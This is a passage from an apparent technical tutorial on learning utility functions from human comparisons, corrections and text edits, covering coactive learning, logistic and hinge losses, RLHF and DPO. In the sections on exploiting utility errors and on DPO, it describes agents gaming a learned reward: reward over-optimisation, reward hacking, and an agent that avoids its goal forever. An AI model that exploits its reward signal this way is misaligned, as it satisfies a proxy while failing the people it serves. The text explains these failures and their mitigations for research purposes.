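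The Baxter users rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average and the other users' results 3.6. Two of the five preferred the other users' results to their own. The study shows that people without robotics expertise can train such a robot in minutes, but it is weak evidence that the robot learned anyone's personal taste. It also had no comparison group that taught the robot by demonstrating whole motions.

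### When a push changes more than the person meant

Losey and colleagues let people push the arm while it was moving. The robot bent the rest of its planned path smoothly around the point of the push and treated the result as the returned trajectory. It then applied the direct update, multiplied by a step size, and replanned the rest of the motion.

In a first study, ten people used this robot and one that yielded to pushes but then went back to its original plan. They needed less force and less time with the robot that learned. On a seven-point scale for how well the robot understood them, they rated it 5.1 and the other robot 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable.

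A person who pushes an arm with seven joints rarely changes only one thing. Suppose the cup robot has the weights (0.5, 2.5) and shows a motion with clearance 1 and uprightness 2.8. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, which raises clearance to 2.5 but accidentally tilts the cup, so uprightness falls to 2.2. With the true weights (1, 2), this is still an improvement, from 6.6 to 6.9. The update adds (1.5, −0.6), so the weights become (2, 1.9). The robot now gives more weight to clearance, as the owner intended, but less to uprightness. If it returns to Task 1, it scores A at 6, B at 5.8 and C at 5.7, so it shows A, the worst of the three.

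Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to correct a single feature. The robot scales the features so that they are equally sensitive, then changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the weights become (2, 2.5), and the robot correctly shows C in Task 1.

This rule can backfire if the accidental change is larger. Suppose the owner straightens the cup by 0.8 but brings it closer to the laptop by 1. The correction is an overall improvement of 0.6, but a learner following the rule concludes only that clearance is bad. The rule also discards real trade-offs, where the owner knowingly accepts some tilt in exchange for more clearance.

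In simulation, the one-feature rule helped when corrections were inaccurate. A simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot at an average of 3.56 time steps with this rule, compared with 5.24 with the full update. The two methods performed the same when corrections were perfectly accurate.

A study with twelve people had more mixed results. The researchers showed participants the desired motion, so the true goal was known. When both the cup's angle and its height above the table were wrong, the one-feature rule learned significantly better weights than the full update. When only the height was wrong, it kept the angle's weight more accurate but learned the height's weight less well. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But the two rules did not differ significantly overall in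 the force participants used, the time they spent or the regret of the motion the arm carried out.

Another approach, in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), is to interpret several corrections together instead of separately.

### Features the robot doesn't have

People sometimes push a robot to correct something it doesn't measure. The robot will attribute the push to whichever of its features happened to change. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes estimating how well the robot's features explain each push, and learning little from pushes they explain badly. In tests on pushes recorded from people, a robot that learned equally from every push picked up significant unintended preferences.

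Ignoring the push keeps the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't show what the person wanted. The algorithm in *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) can ask the rater to explain a correction. After each correction, it checks whether any set of weights would rank all the recorded pairs correctly. If none would, it asks why the returned option is better and adds the answer as a new feature with a weight of zero. It then makes the usual update.

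If the owner returns a motion that is better only because it is quieter, and the robot has no feature for quietness, no weights can rank the two motions correctly. The robot therefore asks why the motion is better and adds quietness as a feature. If the old weights were (1, 1.5) and quietness rose from 1 to 2, the new weights are (1, 1.5, 1), where the last is the weight on quietness.

The regret bound is almost the same, except that its slack term now also includes the part of each improvement that comes from features the robot still lacks. A good answer to "why?" removes the largest of these parts.

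Teso and colleagues tested *Coactive Critiquing* on simulated users. In an artificial problem with 50 features, a learner that had all of them from the start reached zero median loss after 11 rounds. *Coactive Critiquing* started with two features and took 41 rounds, by which time it had about 30. A learner with a fixed 80% of the features never reached zero median loss. In a trip-planning task, *Coactive Critiquing* had acquired about 20 features by round 50 and performed about as well as a learner that had about 75 from the start.

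This method has two difficulties when used with real people. A single mistaken answer can make the record impossible to fit, and the robot may then ask "why?" in every round. Teso and colleagues did not see this happen, but their simulated users made only small errors. People also may not know their own reasons. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to compare situations in which they might want help with a draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no relation to their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on their stated reasons were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their choices.

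That gap is small, and ranking reasons in general is different from explaining a choice just made. Still, it seems safer to use a stated reason to decide which feature to add, and later choices to decide how much that feature matters.

### Learning from edited text

When someone edits a language model's draft, we can infer that they prefer the edited version. They would have made the edit anyway, so this feedback takes no extra effort. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, were the first to apply coactive learning to large language models. They replaced the direct update with a DPO training step. They also proved that average regret still falls towards a level set by the slack, as long as the model's accumulated ranking errors grow more slowly than the number of rounds, though nobody can guarantee that condition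 in advance for large neural networks.

Collecting real edits would have cost too much, so a second language model, trained as an expert, stood in for the user. The learner improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each draft. Tucker and colleagues also compared coactive feedback with choices between two of the learner's drafts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time after training on coactive feedback and 56% after training on choices. For a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. In this comparison, however, the expert wrote five new answers instead of editing the draft, and returned the one that improved on the draft the least. The advantage may therefore come from training on a stronger model's writing, which a real user's small edits might not provide.

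Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, later pointed out that edits can be used as more than preferences. A model can also be trained to imitate the edited text or to reduce the amount of editing needed. Imitation works well if people fix everything they dislike. If they fix only part of it, the model learns to imitate text that is still flawed, but the preference for the edited version over the original remains valid.

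They trained models on edits from two kinds of simulated user. A thorough editor applied every one of its preferences, and a partial editor applied only some of them each time. The table gives the average amount of editing that a thorough editor then had to do, relative to the length of the draft (lower is better):

| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
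|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As expected, imitation improved summaries little when the training edits were partial. But when the edits were thorough, learning only from preferences made summaries worse than no training did. The models trained on preferences had a known tendency to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, though the researchers cut long repetitions before scoring. Combining the two signals worked far better for summaries but brought almost no benefit for emails with partial edits. Misra and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

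Studies of real people suggest that their edits carry information about style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), editing a model's text brought it closer to the participants' own writing, and 58 of 81 said they would prefer to work this way when personal style matters. But an edit can also apply to a single occasion, such as changing the date of a meeting, without reflecting a general preference. The email assistant described in *DoubleAgents* (2025) handles this by having a language model summarise each edit in words and ignore edits that aren't about format or style.

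A draft that someone leaves unchanged is even harder to interpret. The update treats this as acceptance, but the person may have noticed faults and not bothered to fix them. Schmittle and colleagues varied how large a car's error had to be before a simulated teacher corrected it. When the teacher corrected every error, the car learned to avoid stairs and chairs. At the highest threshold, it followed the marked path without avoiding either.

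Human writers can be similarly lenient. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked people to edit a model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. People made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers had expected. The absence of an edit can't show whether the paragraph was already accurate or the person settled for something close enough.

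People may edit a model's writing less even if the model hasn't learned what they want. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people with a personalised writing assistant made 588 edits on average, compared with 1,847 in the comparison group. They also wrote shorter drafts and felt less ownership of them, and the study found no significant difference in satisfaction.

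## When to write down a loss function instead

Clicks and edited drafts often accumulate in a log, and a developer may want to train on it many times. The direct update is badly suited to this because it takes a step of the same size whether or not the weights already rank the two options correctly. A different loss function can make the step size depend on how well the weights already fit the preference.

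### The loss behind the direct update

Gradient descent is the standard way to minimise a loss. It works out the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change (the gradient), then moves the weights a step in the opposite direction. As before, let d be the preferred trajectory's feature vector minus the other one's, so that w·d is the utility gap between them. The linear loss is this gap with its sign reversed:

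linear loss = −w·d = w·φ(other) − w·φ(preferred)

The gradient of this loss is −d for any weights, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds d to the weights, which is the direct update. Wirth and colleagues identified this as the implicit loss in the method for robot arms.

Schmittle and colleagues instead derive the update from a loss that is 0 if the robot shows the trajectory the rater wants and 1 otherwise. Gradient descent can't use this loss because it is flat except where it jumps, so they replace it with an upper bound, 1 − w·d, whose gradient is again −d. The bound holds when the robot has shown its highest-scoring trajectory, since w·d is then zero or negative. For a stored preference that the weights already satisfy, 1 − w·d can be negative, in which case it is no longer an upper bound.

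The linear loss also has no minimum, because doubling any weights that fit the preferences lowers the loss further. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, studied the same loss for classification and kept it finite by limiting the length of the weight vector. With that limit, the best weights point in the direction of the sum of all the recorded differences. In the first two rounds of the cup example, this sum is (−2, 2) + (3, −0.5) = (1, 1.5), which is also the result of the direct update.

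### Replaying a stored preference

Suppose the robot has the weights (1, 1.5) and a developer runs the stored preference "D over E" through the direct update again. This adds (3, −0.5), so the weights become (4, 1). In Task 1, A now scores 12, B scores 6 and C scores 3. The robot picks A, the worst of the three, even though the rater hasn't made a mistake or changed their mind.

Replaying "B over A" as well would change the weights to (2, 3), and the robot would choose correctly in both tasks. But a log rarely contains every preference equally often. If it contains "D over E" twice and "B over A" once, the differences add up to (4, 1), and repeating the whole log only scales these weights up. The robot then keeps choosing against a recorded preference that other weights could have satisfied.

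Live use avoids this problem. With the weights (1, 1.5), the robot already shows D in Task 2, so the rater has nothing to correct. Schmittle and colleagues treat such a round as having no loss. The regret bound also depends on making no update in these rounds, because its proof needs w·d to be zero or negative at every update, and in the replay w·d is 2.25.

But a robot can learn live without updating after every answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims also analyse a robot that collects k answers before each update. Each answer is still about the trajectory the robot scored highest at the time, and the robot uses it only once. The learning term in the regret bound grows by a factor of √k, so updating after every 100 answers makes that term ten times as large.

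### The hinge loss

The hinge loss stops the update once the preferred option is ahead by a fixed margin, usually 1:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − w·d)

While the gap is below 1, the gradient is −d, and a step of size 1 is the same as the direct update. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the weights don't change. Replaying "D over E" has no effect because the gap is already 2.25.

In 2002, Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, used this loss to learn from search logs, counting each clicked result as preferred to every unclicked one above it. Ideally, the learner would find the weights that contradict the fewest of these preferences, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. The ranking support vector machine instead minimises

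½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses).

The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how much the recorded preferences count relative to that term. Joachims points out that this is the same problem as ordinary support vector machine classification on feature differences. After training on a couple of hundred examples, the method ranked results better than Google for a particular group of users.

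For the two cup preferences, any C above 0.65 gives the weights (0.5, 1). These are exactly half the true weights because, by coincidence, the rater gained 2 from each correction and the support vector machine gives each pair a gap of exactly 1. With C this large, storing "D over E" a second time makes no difference.

With C below 0.44, the weights are too short for either gap to reach 1. Both preferences then count fully, and the solution is C × (1, 1.5), which ranks every motion just as the direct update does. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that this holds for classification in general, where a support vector machine that strongly favours short weights gives the same classifier as the linear loss. They also show that the linear loss is robust to labels flipped at random, so the loss that stops at a margin isn't always better.

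Minimising a loss function can also take a lot of computing time. The support vector machine took 20 hours in the Yahoo experiment, even though Shivaswamy and Joachims retrained it only when the record had grown by 10%, usually choosing C again by cross-validation. They repeated the comparison on a million film ratings from the MovieLens website. The direct update again had significantly lower regret and took a small fraction of the computing time.

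### The Bradley–Terry model and the logistic loss

The hinge loss makes no use of how consistently a rater prefers one option. The Bradley–Terry model does, by turning the utility gap into a probability:

P(rater chooses the preferred option) = σ(w·d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·d))

A gap of 0 gives 50%. With the weights (1, 1.5), the gap of 2.25 between D and E gives about 90.5%. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, or equivalently minimise the sum of −log σ(w·d) over all of them. This is the logistic loss. Its gradient takes three steps:

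1. Write z for the gap w·d. The slope of σ(z) is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)).
2. The slope of log σ(z) is this divided by σ(z), which leaves 1 − σ(z). The loss has a minus sign, so its slope is −(1 − σ(z)).
3. Changing the weights changes z in proportion to d, so the gradient is −(1 − σ(w·d)) × d.

A gradient step of size 1 is therefore

w ← w + (1 − σ(w·d)) × d.

This is the direct update multiplied by the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. When the model is confidently wrong, the multiplier is close to 1. When it is confidently right, the multiplier is close to 0. Wirth and colleagues give this as the reason for using sigmoid losses, which limit the effect of large utility differences. Replaying "D over E" from the weights (1, 1.5) now gives three different results:

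| Loss | Multiplier | New weights | Choice in Task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | (4, 1) | A |
| Hinge | 0 | (1, 1.5) | C |
| Logistic | 0.095 | (1.29, 1.45) | C |

The logistic multiplier never reaches zero, so the loss doesn't make replay completely safe. Three replays of "D over E" in a row give weights of about (1.50, 1.42), and the robot narrowly prefers A in Task 1. The robot recovers if the developer also replays the rest of the log. After the three replays, the model gives a 54% chance to the wrong answer for "B over A", so that preference gets a multiplier of 0.54, more than 20 times the multiplier for another "D over E".

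The logistic loss also handles repeated questions with mixed answers. Suppose a rater compares D and E many times and doesn't always choose D. The average step is then

(observed share choosing D − predicted share choosing D) × d.

With the logistic loss, the average step shrinks to zero when the predicted share choosing D matches the human share. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the training as adjusting the predicted win rates until they agree with the human ones. With the linear loss, the average step is the share choosing D minus the share choosing E, times d. This step doesn't depend on the weights, so a rater who chooses D 60% of the time keeps pushing the weights in the same direction, however long training runs.

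If some set of weights agrees with every answer, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss, because scaling up the weights that agree always makes the answers slightly more probable. Developers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights, as in the support vector machine.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other limits of the model, including that it has no outcome for a tie, cannot represent cyclic preferences and gives an option the same utility whatever the alternatives. Ties are the easiest to handle, because one can record a tie as half a preference for each option, which pulls the utility gap towards zero. Raters' habits, such as favouring longer answers, are harder to correct for because the model treats them as part of the utility.

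### From feature lists to neural networks

The logistic loss only needs two utilities, and they can come from a neural network instead of a weighted sum. If U is a network with parameters θ, a gradient step is

θ ← θ + η × (1 − p) × [∇U(preferred) − ∇U(other)],

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the model gave to the rater's answer. ∇U lists how much the utility would change with a small change in each parameter. For a weighted sum, this list is the feature vector φ, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. For a network, the list itself changes during training. The proof of the regret bound adds up fixed feature differences, so it doesn't carry over.

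Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this works for much more complex behaviour than earlier methods could learn. Their raters compared one- or two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. A network gave each moment a utility, and a clip's utility was the sum of these. The network for the robots was small, with two layers of 64 units, while the one for the games processed the screen images without hand-written features.

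Raters made 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. In the robotics tasks, agents trained on the learned utility did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Compared with simulated answers that always matched the true reward, human answers ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except on one task where they were better. Results on the games were mixed, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

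Jain and colleagues' robots needed far fewer corrections, but they did different tasks and used features that experts had designed. A network has to learn what matters from the comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues reused stored answers, which the logistic loss allows, but they also kept collecting new ones. When they gathered all the answers at the beginning, the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. A better loss can't make up for having no comparisons of behaviour the agent learned after the answers were collected.

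"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested training the network to predict each clip's true total reward, using squared error, instead of fitting comparisons with the logistic loss. This worked much worse on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the games, neither approach was consistently better.

Language model developers have kept the logistic loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual design for a reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts words with a linear layer that produces a single score. These models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The last layer is again a weighted sum of features, but the network computes the features. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers train such models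 by updating the whole network, including the last layer. One of their experiments goes through the data 50 times. With the linear loss, those repeated passes would keep widening the gaps however well the model already fitted the data.

Other parts of the 2017 method have changed. Christiano and colleagues added up utilities over time. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the reward model scores the whole answer once, at its final token. This recipe also uses a fixed dataset labelled by people, a language model or both. Direct preference optimisation applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself.

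*GRAM* (2025) describes a newer alternative, generative reward models, which also change the output. These models receive both answers as text and learn to output the label of the better one. The probability of that label serves as a score between 0 and 1. Developers can train them like any other language model.

### Keeping a distribution over the weights

All the methods so far give a single set of weights, with no indication of how far to trust it. A Bayesian fit gives a probability distribution over possible sets. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each set before any answers are recorded, and multiplies this by the probability of the recorded answers given that set. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

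Suppose the cup robot considers only three sets of weights, all equally likely at first, and has recorded "B over A" and "D over E". With the Bradley–Terry model, the calculation gives:

| Weights | Probability of both answers | Updated probability | Better motion in Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 0.661 | 45.9% | F |
| (1, 2) | 0.776 | 53.9% | G |
| (4, 1) | 0.002 | 0.2% | F |

The robot can be almost certain about Task 1, where the first two sets both lead to C. It should be much less sure about Task 3, the choice between F = (1.8, 1) and G = (0, 2). G is more likely to be the better motion, but F has a slightly higher average utility (3.58 against 3.54) because F would be better by a larger margin if it were the better motion. The robot could show F or ask the rater first. With only the estimate (1, 1.5), it would show F without any sign that the choice was close.

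Real weights vary continuously, so the robot can't list every possibility and usually draws a large sample from the distribution instead. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) used 200,000 draws for each fit and discarded the first half to give the sampler time to converge. Each fit took 80 to 150 seconds, and the robot needed a new one after every preference.

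For comparison, they used a linear program that took less than 0.1 seconds. It minimises a version of the linear loss that counts contradicted preferences double, and keeps every weight between −1 and 1. For the two cup preferences, it gives the weights (1, 1), which score A, B and C equally, so a simple method can leave some choices open. The linear program did better than the Bayesian fits in a grid world and about as well as the best of them at balancing a bicycle. At swinging up a pendulum, it improved fastest at first, but the Bayesian fit that used only the most probable weights eventually did better.

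The extra computation therefore brought no consistent benefit. However, the simulated rater never made a mistake, and the researchers left noisy preferences for later work. The robots also didn't use the uncertainty to choose their questions, which is one of the main reasons to estimate it.

Some approximations need less computation. Schmittle and colleagues mention Losey and O'Malley's extension of the direct update, which tracks uncertainty with a Kalman filter. The filter stores a best estimate and a measure of its likely error, and revises both after each correction. Christiano and colleagues trained three neural networks on different random samples of the comparisons and used their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. They then asked raters about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than asking about random clips, so disagreement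 between a few networks isn't always a good guide to which clips to ask about next.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes the developer has already decided to learn a utility function. "Live" means that each answer corrects what the robot has just shown, and the robot uses that answer once.

| Feedback | Utility | Uncertainty estimate needed? | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
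| Live | Weighted sum | No | Direct update | Unsafe to replay old answers |
| Live | Weighted sum | Yes | Kalman filter | Only approximates the distribution |
| Stored | Weighted sum | No | Hinge or logistic loss, with a penalty on long weights | Needs retraining as the record grows |
| Stored | Weighted sum | Yes | Bayesian fit by sampling | Can take minutes per fit |
| Live or stored | Neural network | No | Logistic loss | Needs many comparisons, and new ones as behaviour changes |
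| Live or stored | Neural network | Yes | Several networks trained with the logistic loss | Multiplies training cost and gives only a rough estimate |

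## Turning the learned utility into behaviour

The cup robot can carry out whichever of its planner's motions scores highest. But most agents choose their actions one at a time, and there are too many possible sequences to list. A developer can give the utility to a planner or a reinforcement learner, or train a policy whose own probabilities express the utility. The developer can also skip learning a utility and use comparisons only to decide which way to change the policy.

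### Planning with a learned cost

In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead. It picks the plan that minimises an objective function, carries out the first action and plans again. Engineers usually tune the objective function by hand. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, learned it from human comparisons instead.

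Their simulated machine has three masses joined by springs. The controller pushes the outer two to bring all three to rest. At each step the cost penalises positions, speeds and forces, in a quadratic formula with 24 adjustable numbers. Krupa and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories from randomly tuned controllers, drew pairs from them and fitted the 24 numbers with the logistic loss. Despite the paper's title, the rater was a formula that always preferred the trajectory with the lower cost under a hidden objective. This made it possible to measure how much the learned objective lost:

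| Training comparisons | Test pairs ranked correctly | Hidden cost, relative to using the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| None (random numbers) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the controller's cost was only 1.3% above that of a controller that knew the hidden objective. However, the method used more feedback than the table suggests. For each row, the researchers fitted 20 objectives from different starting points and kept the one that ranked the 500 test pairs best, so even the row for 20 comparisons relied on 500 more.

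The middle column shows reward accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the learned utility ranks the preferred option higher. It did not reliably predict behaviour. Random numbers ranked 83% of the pairs correctly but produced a cost 83% too high, and the objective trained on 100 comparisons controlled the machine worse than the one trained on 60.

The gap was wider in a further test, where the simulated rater preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner. A quadratic cost can't express that preference exactly. An objective trained on 20 comparisons ranked 91% of test pairs correctly, against 83% for random numbers, but the machine took a median of 16 steps to settle instead of 10. After 1,000 comparisons, the median was 8. The test pairs come from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs, but a controller searches for new ones.

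### Which step earned the preference?

A reinforcement learner needs an estimate of how good each action was, but the rater has only compared whole trajectories. Working out which steps deserve the credit is the temporal credit assignment problem.

The utility splits naturally into a reward for each step if every feature of a trajectory is a total over its steps, such as the total tilt of the cup. Then w·φ is also a sum over steps, and each step's reward is w times that step's features. This fails for a feature such as the closest distance to the laptop, because one near miss counts the same as ten. The designer can fix this by adding the closest distance so far to the robot's state and penalizing the robot whenever that distance falls. Otherwise, the robot can receive the whole utility at the end, as is usual for language models, and the reinforcement learning algorithm has to estimate how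 much each step contributed.

A neural network that scores individual steps may find a split that fits every recorded answer and is still wrong. Suppose each motion of the cup consists of a lift and a swing, and the rater has compared only the first two motions in this table:

| Motion | True utility (lift + swing) | Learned utility (lift + swing) |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky lift, wide swing | 1 + 5 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
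| Smooth lift, direct swing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Jerky lift, direct swing | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Smooth lift, wide swing | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The learned totals for the recorded motions are exactly right, but the robot now combines the jerky lift with the direct swing, which is the worst of the four combinations. A wrong split does no harm as long as the totals are right for every motion the robot could make. Problems arise when the robot recombines steps in ways nobody has compared.

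*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) scores whole segments of recorded behaviour rather than single steps. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment a weight that grows exponentially with the segment's score. In simulated walking and manipulation tasks, this consistently did better than existing methods, using labels from an oracle with access to the true rewards or similar expert measures. The method also imitates bad actions in good segments, so it needs other segments in which the same actions turned out badly.

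*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the opposite approach, comparing each trajectory with expert behaviour and giving more weight to the steps it identifies as important. This requires expert demonstrations as well as preference comparisons.

Comparing clips of equal length fails to detect another error. Adding 1 to the utility of every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so it doesn't affect any comparison. But if the robot can choose how long to take, the change may reward it for never finishing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If adding a constant makes it gain 1 point per step instead, its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues suggest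 this may be one reason why researchers often make all episodes the same length.

### When the agent exploits errors in the utility

The robot in the first section had slightly wrong weights. It ranked every known motion correctly, then chose a new one that emptied the cup. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 options is more likely to find a motion like this, which the utility function overrates, than one that picks the best of 10.

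Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in 2023 by optimising language models against an imperfect reward model and checking the results with a stronger one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that the learned reward can keep rising while the true preference levels off or falls. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers.

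This happens partly because the reward model learned from the original policy's answers, which the trained policy no longer gives. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects for this shift by repeatedly refitting the reward model to be accurate on the current policy's answers, without collecting new comparisons. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this did better than direct preference optimisation (DPO) and the usual method of training the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

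New comparisons also help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, though the gains shrank with each round.

The usual safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the one it started from. The penalty keeps the agent near behaviour where the learned utility is likely to be accurate. It also limits how much the agent can improve if the reference policy is poor.

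### A policy that encodes its own utility

This penalty makes it possible to dispense with a separate utility function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective

average U(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trajectories that π produces. It is zero if the two policies are the same. The constant β sets how much leaving the reference policy costs. The derivation has four steps:

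1. **Find the best policy.** Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when π = π*.
2. **Solve for the utility.** Taking logarithms gives U(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
3. **Subtract.** The two trajectories in a comparison belong to the same task, so they share the same Z, and it cancels from the difference in utility. This matters because calculating Z for a language model would mean adding up over every possible answer.
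4. **Use the logistic loss.** Replace π* with the policy in training, and put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model.

The result is

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(other)/π_ref(other)]).

Let p be the probability inside the logarithm, which is how likely the policy's implied utility makes the recorded answer. A gradient step on the policy's parameters θ is

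θ ← θ + ηβ × (1 − p) × [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(other)],

where η is the step size. As with a separate utility, the step shrinks once the policy agrees with the rater. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

Task 1 provides a worked example, where A = (3, 0), B = (1, 2) and C = (0, 3), and the rater prefers B to A. Suppose the policy chooses each motion with a probability proportional to e^(w·φ), the reference policy chooses all three equally often, and β and η are both 1. At the start w is (0, 0), so p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The difference between the two gradients is φ(B) − φ(A) = (−2, 2). The step adds half of this difference to w, so w becomes (−1, 1) and the loss falls to 0.02. The policy now chooses A 0.2% of the time, B 12% and C 88%.

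The logistic loss would produce exactly this step for a separate utility function. If the policy instead had an independent parameter for each motion, the same step would raise B from 33% to 51% and lower C from 33% to 31%, even though C is the best motion. DPO can generalise from B to C only if the policy represents them in a related way.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO, and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It also doesn't require the model to generate new answers during training.

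But the loss depends only on the recorded trajectories. If the policy's probabilities for A and B both fall by nine tenths, their ratio is unchanged and so is the loss. The lost probability moves to other trajectories, which could include one where the robot throws the cup, and no recorded preference penalises that. β also doesn't reliably limit how far the policy shifts. If "B over A" is the only recorded preference, the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that direct methods over-optimise too, sometimes before completing one pass through the data.

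### Comparing DPO with a separate utility

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which approach does better under the penalised objective. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the answer depends on what each model can represent:

| | Utility model can represent the true utility | Utility model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | Equally good | DPO at least as good |
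| **Policy model cannot** | Separate utility at least as good | Either may be better |

Learning a separate utility helps when the policy model is too limited to represent the optimal policy, because reinforcement learning can search for the policy with the highest utility among those the model can represent. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest utility. But a poor utility model loses information from the comparisons that DPO could have used.

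Shi and colleagues find that a separate utility has an advantage when data is limited. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A reward model only has to judge the finished answer, but DPO's policy must reflect, at each token, how good the likely continuations are, which brings back the credit problem. In one constructed two-token task, the true utility depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the second quantity is about 14 times the first. The faster rate requires an estimator that limits how many features it uses, and the version that is practical to compute has a weaker guarantee.

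Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on a language model with 774 million parameters and used another trained model as the true utility. They compared reinforcement learning on a separate utility model with online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Reinforcement learning did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they restricted the utility model instead. In a further test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate utility model learned the preferences better than DPO as the data became scarcer. These models are small, but the researchers cite several larger studies with the same pattern.

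The main reasons to use DPO are therefore its simplicity and the possibility that the available reward model is poor. Its derivation assumes that the agent makes a single choice or that each action has a predictable result. A language model meets this condition because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, but a robot with a sticking joint may move differently each time it receives the same command.

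### Do people judge by the sum or by regret?

Short clips make the credit problem easier, but the rater has to judge behaviour that stops halfway. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories to avoid this, but notes that the harder credit problem may have added noise to its results.

Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of utilities. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by each clip's regret instead. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

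regret = V(start) − [sum of utilities in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the total utility that the best policy could still collect from that point.

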